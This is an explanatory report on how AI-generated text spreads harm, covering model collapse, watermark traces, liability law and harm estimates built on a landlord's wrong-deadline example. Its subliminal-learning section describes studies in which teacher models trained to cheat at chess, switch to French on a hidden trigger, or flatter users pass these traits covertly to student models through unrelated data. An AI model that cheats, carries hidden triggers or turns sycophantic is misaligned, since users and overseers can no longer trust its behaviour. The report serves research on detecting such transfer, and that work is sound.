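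A bounded error can still be larger than it would have been without model text. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept the old data, and details such as glasses tended to disappear. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a result called strong model collapse, in which even a small share of model text keeps a model's error from falling below a certain level as its corpus grows, though the model doesn't get steadily worse.

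Old human text also can't cover new subjects, such as software released in 2026. Now that programmers ask so few questions on Stack Overflow, model text may make up a larger share of the text a later model can learn from about new software than of the web as a whole.

### Realistic mixtures and filters

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models on web text, model-generated text or a mixture of the two, and measured how well each model predicted a varied collection of English text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters, which are their adjustable numbers.

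The type of model text made a large difference. With a large enough corpus, training reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model than when all of it was ordinary web text. Rephrased pages alone brought no such gain. Textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from keywords gave clearly worse results on their own. They helped when they made up a third of a large corpus but were harmful at two-thirds. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but the mixtures with textbook-style text showed patterns that theories of collapse predict.

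A rephrased page keeps much of what a person wrote, which may be why it does less harm. That is somewhat reassuring, since most writing requests to ChatGPT also start from the user's own text. But Kang and colleagues chose the pages, the model and the instructions, and they studied only one round of training. The web contains text from many models, and some pages may already have gone through several. A model that predicts English text well may also still get facts wrong.

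Developers could filter out AI text, but detectors would miss some of it. If AI text makes up 30% of a crawl, a detector that removes 72% of it, along with 4.5% of the human pages, would reduce its share to about 11%. Those rates are similar to the ones Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text.

Other methods are meant to make training less sensitive to model text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if enough real data goes into every round. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores tokens that the model predicts with high confidence, since these are more typical of model text. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much model text before they began to collapse.

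*SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which language models trained repeatedly on model text stayed fluent but became less factually accurate, so a developer may not notice the damage from how a model writes alone. The paper also reports that earlier studies of collapse offered no procedure for judging an unlabeled corpus, the kind developers get from the web.

### Watermark traces in a trained model

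If the model text carried a watermark, the company with the key can test whether another model was trained on it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used the green-list scheme with a quarter of the vocabulary on each green list. They fed watermarked text into the suspect model and recorded its most likely next token at each position. If the model had not been trained on watermarked text, about 25% of these predictions should be green. If 25.5% of 225,000 predictions are green, the surplus is 1,125, while chance typically moves the count by about 205. This difference would be far too small to detect in a single answer, but it is very clear over so many predictions.

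In the main experiment, the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) a model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 instructions and answers from another model. They varied the share of watermarked text. The table shows the smallest share for which they report clear detection.

| What the tester can see | Does the tester have the watermarked training texts? | Watermarked share | Chance of such a result without training on watermarked text |
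|---|---|---|---|
| The model's token predictions | Yes | 1% | Below 1 in 10³⁰ |
| The model's token predictions | No | 5% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Only its written answers | Yes | 1% | Below 1 in 10 billion |
| Only its written answers | No | 10% | Below 1 in 100,000 |

A tester who sees only written answers needs about 10,000 of them, which yielded 600,000 usable tokens in these experiments. Most chatbots offer only this kind of access. The last row would apply to a company that doesn't know which of its outputs another developer used.

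The test also has to exclude repeated phrases, because a model may copy a watermarked phrase from earlier in the text, which would look like a trace from training. When Sander and colleagues didn't exclude such repetitions, the test wrongly flagged models that had never seen watermarked text. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), if a watermark doesn't steer each token separately, a model that has never seen watermarked text but has a similar writing style may also predict green tokens more often than chance.

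Developers can weaken the trace but may not remove it. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model again on human text, the probability of seeing such a strong trace by chance rose from about 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10⁸, so the evidence was still very strong. The strength of the trace also depended heavily on the watermark's design. In a smaller test using only written answers, the trace was very strong when the green list depended on one preceding token, but too weak to count as evidence when the list depended on four.

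Newer watermarks also leave traces in models trained on watermarked text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model solve math problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 of its worked solutions. All three watermarks they tested, including their own TextSeal and a version of SynthID-Text, left clear traces in the smaller model. The lists of favored tokens depended on three preceding tokens. However, every solution was watermarked, and the researchers had the training texts and could see the smaller model's predictions. They scored 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens for each watermark.

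Training on a provider's watermarked text would be much harder to detect if the text came from a web crawl. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that detection depends partly on the watermarked share of all the training text. One provider's watermarked pages may be a tiny fraction of a web corpus. A positive result also doesn't show whether the developer copied the provider's outputs on purpose or picked them up from other people's websites.

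### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out false or biased statements may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. Cloud and co-authors call this subliminal learning in a 2026 *Nature* study. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. After this training, the student was more likely to name the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

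The effect appeared when teacher and student were copies of the same base model, meaning the trained model before the researchers changed either copy. It didn't appear when the base models differed, as with GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The proposed explanation is that two copies with the same internal numbers respond to training in similar ways, so adjusting the student to match the teacher's number sequences also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that much of the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

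The result can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In one case, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%, but it was only about 13% when the researchers left out the standard instruction that had opened every training example. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model.

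In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning when they trained the whole model. The teacher and student didn't need to share a base model, but the transfer was much weaker when they didn't. In one family of small models, 97% of the students with the teacher's base model gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the teacher's and students' base models had started from different random numbers and read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

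More worrying traits can pass between models with the same base. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game, then trained a student model on number sequences from that teacher. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such requests and never for requests with men's names. In every experiment, the students showed the trait less strongly than their teachers.

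These experiments are more like deliberately training on a model's outputs than picking them up by accident. A company that trains a new model on outputs from another model built on the same base could pass on a flaw that its filters can't find. A web crawl mixes text from many models and people, which should greatly dilute any one model's hidden pattern.

Unlike the number sequences, selected ordinary text can also carry a trait to a student with a different base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selected 25,000 pairs of answers from a collection of 740,000 used to teach models which answers people prefer. Training on this selection made models more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter or agree with the user. But someone has to choose the examples for this purpose, which wouldn't happen by accident in a crawl.

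### What may reach later users

The evidence for effects on people is mostly indirect. AI-generated pages get into training corpora, and experiments show that models learn from other models' text. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones, but they infer this from the share of AI text on the web and didn't test newer models.

A neighbor's public post about the false thirty-day deadline in the landlord's letter might enter a crawl and pass the filters, but one post among billions of pages would probably have little effect on a model. A later chatbot would be more likely to repeat the mistake to other tenants if it appeared on thousands of sites, perhaps because their owners had asked similar chatbots. The theory of model collapse also suggests that models lose unusual local rules more easily than common ones, although none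 of these studies measured wrong legal advice.

A chatbot can also give the tenant a wrong answer that wasn't in its training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat an error from a page published that morning. To tell the two routes apart, researchers would have to ask the question with web search turned off. Even then, the model might have learned the mistake from text written by people, who were posting wrong deadlines long before ChatGPT.

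The evidence on style is similarly incomplete. In Parikh's study, newer versions of several models gave more common one-word answers. AI text in training corpora might be one reason, but his tests pointed more to the later training on examples of good replies.

A more direct experiment would train one model on a recent crawl and another on a copy in which the likely AI pages are replaced with human pages on the same subjects. Researchers could then compare the models' factual errors and the variety of their answers, with web search turned off. They should include questions about rare facts and local rules, where the theory predicts the largest losses. The human pages would mostly have to come from before 2022, so the comparison would work best for subjects that haven't changed since then.

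## Assessing harms that pass through other people

A wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer can reach tenants through a letter, a neighbor's post or a later chatbot's answer. Many safety tests can't detect this spread because they score only what a model writes to the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), graders rate advice from 1 to 7 by how likely it is to harm the particular user who asked for it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) scores replies to a user's first message, along with 229 conversations of two to five turns.

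The landlord who asked for a firm, polite letter got one and would probably rate the chatbot highly, but the tenant who lost thirty days in which to object took no part in the conversation. The mistake may also be too rare for a small test to find. If one letter in a hundred contains it, a test with 100 requests has a 37% chance of missing it.

An assistant can harm other people by serving its user well. In simulations from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that helped one user could greatly reduce a bystander's control over their shared surroundings, even when another action would have benefited both people.

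Research on such effects is recent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026, of assistants designed for one person that ended up involving others. It lists 118 distinct risks, 94 of them supported by experiments, interviews or tests in the reviewed studies. It also describes five ways in which other people become involved, such as sharing an account or speaking near a device that is listening. None of the five covers text that people keep copying and forwarding after the conversation ends.

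### Estimating how many people are harmed

A rough estimate can follow the text from the model to the people it harms:

people harmed = outputs × error rate × share passed on × share missed by checks × recipients per text × chance of harm

Suppose landlords and building managers ask a chatbot for a million notices in a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | Value | Running total | What researchers know about this step |
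|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 notices | Providers can count requests but publish only broad categories |
| Error rate | 1% | 10,000 wrong notices | Measured for some tasks, such as legal citations |
| Share passed on | 20% | 2,000 | Mostly unmeasured |
| Share missed by checks | 30% | 600 | Measured for a few kinds of check |
| Recipients per text | 50 | 30,000 readers | Mostly unmeasured for private messages |
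| Chance of harm | 0.1% | 30 people | Mostly unmeasured |

Without the chatbot, people would have written the notices themselves and made mistakes too. If their error rate were 0.8% and the other steps stayed the same, their mistakes would have harmed 24 tenants. In that case, using the chatbot harms 6 more tenants.

| Changed assumption | Harmed with chatbot | Harmed without it | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
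| None | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Chatbot's error rate is 1.2% | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Chatbot's error rate is 0.7% | 21 | 24 | −3 |
| Checks miss 36% of the chatbot's errors but 30% of human ones | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| People would have written only half as many notices | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Each notice reaches 500 people | 300 | 240 | 60 |

Doubling the value assumed for any step doubles the estimated number of people harmed by chatbot notices. The most important step for this total is therefore the one whose assumed value could be furthest off, probably the number of recipients or the chance of harm. The net harm also depends heavily on small differences between chatbots and people. Raising the chatbot's error rate by a fifth doubles the net harm, while lowering it to 0.7% produces a net benefit.

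Each added step makes the estimate more uncertain. Suppose the share passed on, the number of recipients and the chance of harm could each be three times higher or lower. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the chatbot's notices could harm as few as 1 person or as many as 810. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the likely range narrows to between 4.5 and 200 people, a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power of √3) either way.

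Comparing the harm from chatbots and from people can be easier than estimating the total. If 1% of chatbot-written notices and 0.8% of human-written ones contain an error, and the remaining steps are the same for both, the chatbot harms 25% more people, whatever the values of those steps. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in error rates at the 5% significance level, a researcher would have to check about 35,000 notices of each kind.

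Multiplying averages can also mislead when the steps are related. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong notices are meant for 10 readers each and 200 are meant for 410, which gives the same average of 50. Managers check the widely read notices more carefully, so they miss 32% of those with 10 readers and 12% of those with 410, which is still 30% overall. But the missed notices reach only 15,600 people, about half the 30,000 that multiplying the averages gives. Multiplying averages can also give too low a figure, if the people who check least have the most readers.

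### From the model to society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. Capability tests examine the model and its output, for example by measuring how often it gives a wrong deadline. Human interaction studies look at how people use or react to the output, such as whether landlords notice the mistake and tenants believe it. Systemic impact evaluations consider effects on a whole society, economy or institution, which here might mean fewer valid objections reaching the housing courts.

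The researchers adapted this approach from safety engineering, where testing each part separately can miss failures that arise when the parts work together. In October 2023, they found that most evaluations of generative AI covered the capability layer and few covered the other two. They also noted that an effect too small to detect in individual conversations can become visible across a society.

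In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) focus on how the parts of a product affect one another before the user sees a result. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a model writes a response. A passing moment of stress leads to a formal report. Each company usually sees and controls only its own component, so it may be hard to tell which component to fix.

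An assessment of the landlord's letter would need to examine how the product combined the model with any templates or legal databases, and then follow the letter to the tenants. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models. They found that most safeguards had supporting arguments but no measurements of their effects, and that proposals for human oversight often didn't specify who should review the output or whether that person could overrule it.

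### What different studies can prove

No single kind of study can fill in the whole estimate.

| Study design | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on recipients | Whether a text changes what readers think or do | How often people encounter such texts |
| Comparisons before and after adoption | How a tool's arrival affected real outcomes, given a suitable comparison group | Which step caused the effect |
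| Audits of public text | How common AI text or a checkable error is | Private messages and effects on readers |
| Incident reports | That a harm happened, and often how | How frequent it is |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of chat logs | What users ask for and what the model answers | What users do with the answer |

Experiments on recipients give the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign who reads which text. Studies of emails and political paragraphs have used this design, but their readers had little at stake. An experiment on wrong deadlines would have to use imaginary notices, because sending tenants false information about their rights would be unethical.

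Researchers can study real consequences by comparing changes over time in places with and without a chatbot. Suppose missed deadlines rise from 40 to 52 per 10,000 tenants in cities where landlords adopt a chatbot, and from 40 to 46 in similar cities where they don't. The estimated effect is the rise of 12 minus the rise of 6, or 6 per 10,000. This assumes that missed deadlines would have changed by the same amount in both groups of cities without the chatbot. A new housing law in one group could make that assumption false.

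Audits work best for errors that outsiders can verify, such as invented citations. Incident reports can reveal a type of harm that nobody thought to test for. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that public collections had indexed over a thousand AI failures by mid-2025. But a growing number of reports could mean more harm, more use of AI or more attention to the problem. Incident reports also miss harms that people don't discover, as when a tenant never learns the correct deadline.

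In a privacy-preserving analysis of chat logs, software sorts the conversations and releases only totals, so researchers don't have to read individual chats. A provider could count requests for rent notices this way and check the deadlines in the answers against local law. A week later, it could ask a random sample of those users whether they had sent the notice and to how many people. Some users would forget or refuse to answer, but even a rough survey would provide estimates of both, which are now mostly guesswork.

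### Harms too small for anyone to notice

The estimate so far counts separate cases of harm caused by errors. Other harms consist of many small effects in the same direction and often involve no false statements.

Suppose AI-written notices sound so confident that 9.9% of tenants object to a rent increase instead of 10%. Among a million tenants, 1,000 who would have objected do not. None of them can know that the wording stopped them, so none can complain about it. An experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. If another chatbot made tenants slightly more likely to object, the two effects could cancel out, so the direction of each effect matters as much as its size.

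Trust can decline in a similar way. Once employers on Freelancer.com began to discount good letters, a careful applicant who had never used AI could lose a job and be unable to trace the loss to any one message.

Lost variety also leaves no identifiable victim. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that each loss of variety looks small, but that together these losses could weaken people's influence over their own culture. In this view, minorities lose most directly, since models tend to drop what is rare in their training data, but everyone loses access to unusual ideas. Rios-Sialer doesn't measure these long-term effects, but makes the useful practical point that people have to decide which differences matter before anyone can measure how much has been lost.

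Laws aimed at disasters don't cover such harms. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft proposal to block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A slight loss of trust among millions of people would never meet that threshold, though the threshold may be sensible for keeping a model off the market.

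Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and a tax can make those who cause it pay. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list misinformation as a possible externality of AI. A tax doesn't require a victim to come forward, and the revenue could pay for oversight. But it has to be based on something measurable. A tax on every token would be the same for a charity's clear translation as for a misleading notice of the same length. Faivre and Cen also warn that taxes may be poorly suited to some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

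### Who should answer for the harm?

The landlord signed the letter, but others helped produce it. In a variation of the case, a property company offers landlords a letter-writing program built on another company's model. The landlord, the property company (the deployer) and the model's developer could then all be responsible for the thirty-day deadline.

The landlord had the most control over this letter, and could have looked up the deadline or decided not to send it. This is the main argument for holding the signer responsible, and courts have generally applied it to lawyers who file invented citations. The argument is weaker for someone with no legal training, who may not realize that the deadline needs checking. The property company chose the model, wrote its instructions and could have added a database of local rules. The developer could do a great deal to change how often the model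 invents deadlines, though it had no control over this letter.

Whether a party can foresee an error depends on the scale at which it works. In the invented example, a landlord who sends one notice faces a 1% chance of an error and might reasonably not expect one. A developer whose model writes a million notices can expect about 10,000 errors, even if it can't tell which notices will contain them. Developers can reply that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that by the same argument publishers of legal handbooks would be responsible for every misreading.

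Many economists would place responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If users passed on 200,000 of the million notices and spent ten minutes checking the deadline in each, the checking would take over 33,000 hours. A property company would only have to connect its program to a database of deadlines once. But the landlord may be the only one who knows when the tenant moved in, which can affect the correct date. If developers paid for every mistake, landlords would have less reason to check, and developers might stop their chatbots from helping with legal letters at all. If only landlords paid, developers would have little financial reason to fix errors that users don't notice.

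Anthropic's guidance for Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), makes a related distinction between causing a harm directly and helping a person who then causes it. Claude is told to consider which of these it would be doing, though the guidance describes being a distant cause as bad too. The guidance also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. It is about how a model should behave and doesn't settle who should pay for a harm.

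### Law and proposed laws

American law is still unclear on that question. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior figures in the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new rules, but that few precedents show how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to do so:

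| Proposal | Who could be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025 bill) | Developers for defective design or failure to warn, and deployers for misuse or unauthorized changes |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers that don't take care to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (by October 2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents involved in hacking |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers whose agents harm others |

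The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and able to pay, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would often direct claims toward the developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act as a step toward treating AI like other products. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would add criminal liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

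The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act comes closest to addressing harm to outsiders. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). But a news release from Representative Lori Trahan, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the act as a response to harms by AI agents, and a landlord who pastes a chatbot's letter into an email isn't using an agent.

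The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for new rules. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The Act sets out what companies must do, which is separate from how an injured person gets compensated.

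The tenant would face another obstacle under many product liability rules, which focus on injury and property damage rather than purely financial losses. She would also have to show that the wrong deadline harmed her, for instance because a timely objection would have succeeded.

A court would probably use a different counterfactual from the one in the estimate. To decide whether landlords should use chatbots, a city would compare the 30 people harmed with the 24 whom human drafts would have harmed. A court would ask what would have happened if this tenant's notice had given the right deadline. The landlord couldn't escape responsibility by showing that people make similar mistakes, so all 30 tenants might have a claim, not just 6.

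### Counting benefits the same way

Recipients can also gain from someone else's use of a chatbot. In the invented example, suppose 5% of the chatbot's notices tell tenants where to get free legal advice, compared with 4% of human ones. Landlords use 20% of the notices and leave the line in 60% of those, each notice reaches 50 people, and 0.1% of readers get help that they would otherwise have missed:

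1,000,000 × 5% × 20% × 60% × 50 × 0.1% = 300 people helped

Human notices would have helped 240, so 60 more people benefit. This doesn't simply outweigh the harm to 6 additional people, because losing a home is much worse than missing a useful conversation with an adviser, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. An assessment should therefore report both numbers, how serious the effects are, and who experiences them.

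Benefits need the same quality of evidence as harms. The time a landlord saves doesn't benefit tenants unless it leads to something like faster repairs. Security fixes in widely used software, such as those in curl, more clearly benefit people other than the one who used the chatbot.

### Where to intervene

A remedy can change any step in the chain. The effects in this table are invented and show only how to compare them.

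| Where | Possible remedy | Changed step | People harmed, instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer reduces errors about deadlines | Error rate falls from 1% to 0.7% | 21 |
| Interface | The program asks for the city and links to the local rule | Share of wrong notices passed on falls from 20% to 12% | 18 |
| Intermediary | A property company checks dates automatically before sending | Share missed falls from 30% to 10% | 10 |
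| Recipient | The city tells all tenants the correct deadline | Chance of harm falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 15 |

If the four remedies worked independently, they would reduce the number to about 2. But they may fail on the same notices. For example, an unusual local exception could be missing from the model's training data, the linked rule and the property company's database.

Changing the model helps every user at once, but it can make the model less helpful. In the bystander simulations, the researchers tried an objective that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's control over their surroundings. Across 110 simulated layouts, this objective significantly reduced how well the assistant served its user.

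Specific feedback may avoid some of this trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that could do favors for one team at the expense of another that wasn't present. In cases designed to tempt them, 43.9% of the favors caused harm. A penalty for harm reduced this to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer requests, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that identified the exact code responsible for a failure reduced harmful favors to 20.7%, while agents granted 87% of requests. These were simulations in which software tests could reveal the damage. A wrong deadline doesn't produce an error message, so someone would first have to build a reliable check for it.

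Interface warnings are easy to add, but general warnings may have as little effect as they did in the experiments with political paragraphs. A link to the correct rule beside the deadline would give the landlord something specific to check, though it would still need testing.

Protecting recipients directly works whoever made the mistake. If the city's information halves the chance of harm, the number of people harmed falls from 30 to 15 with the chatbot, and from 24 to 12 with human drafts. The net harm from using the chatbot falls by only 3, from 6 to 3, but the information protects 15 people if landlords use chatbots and 12 if they don't.
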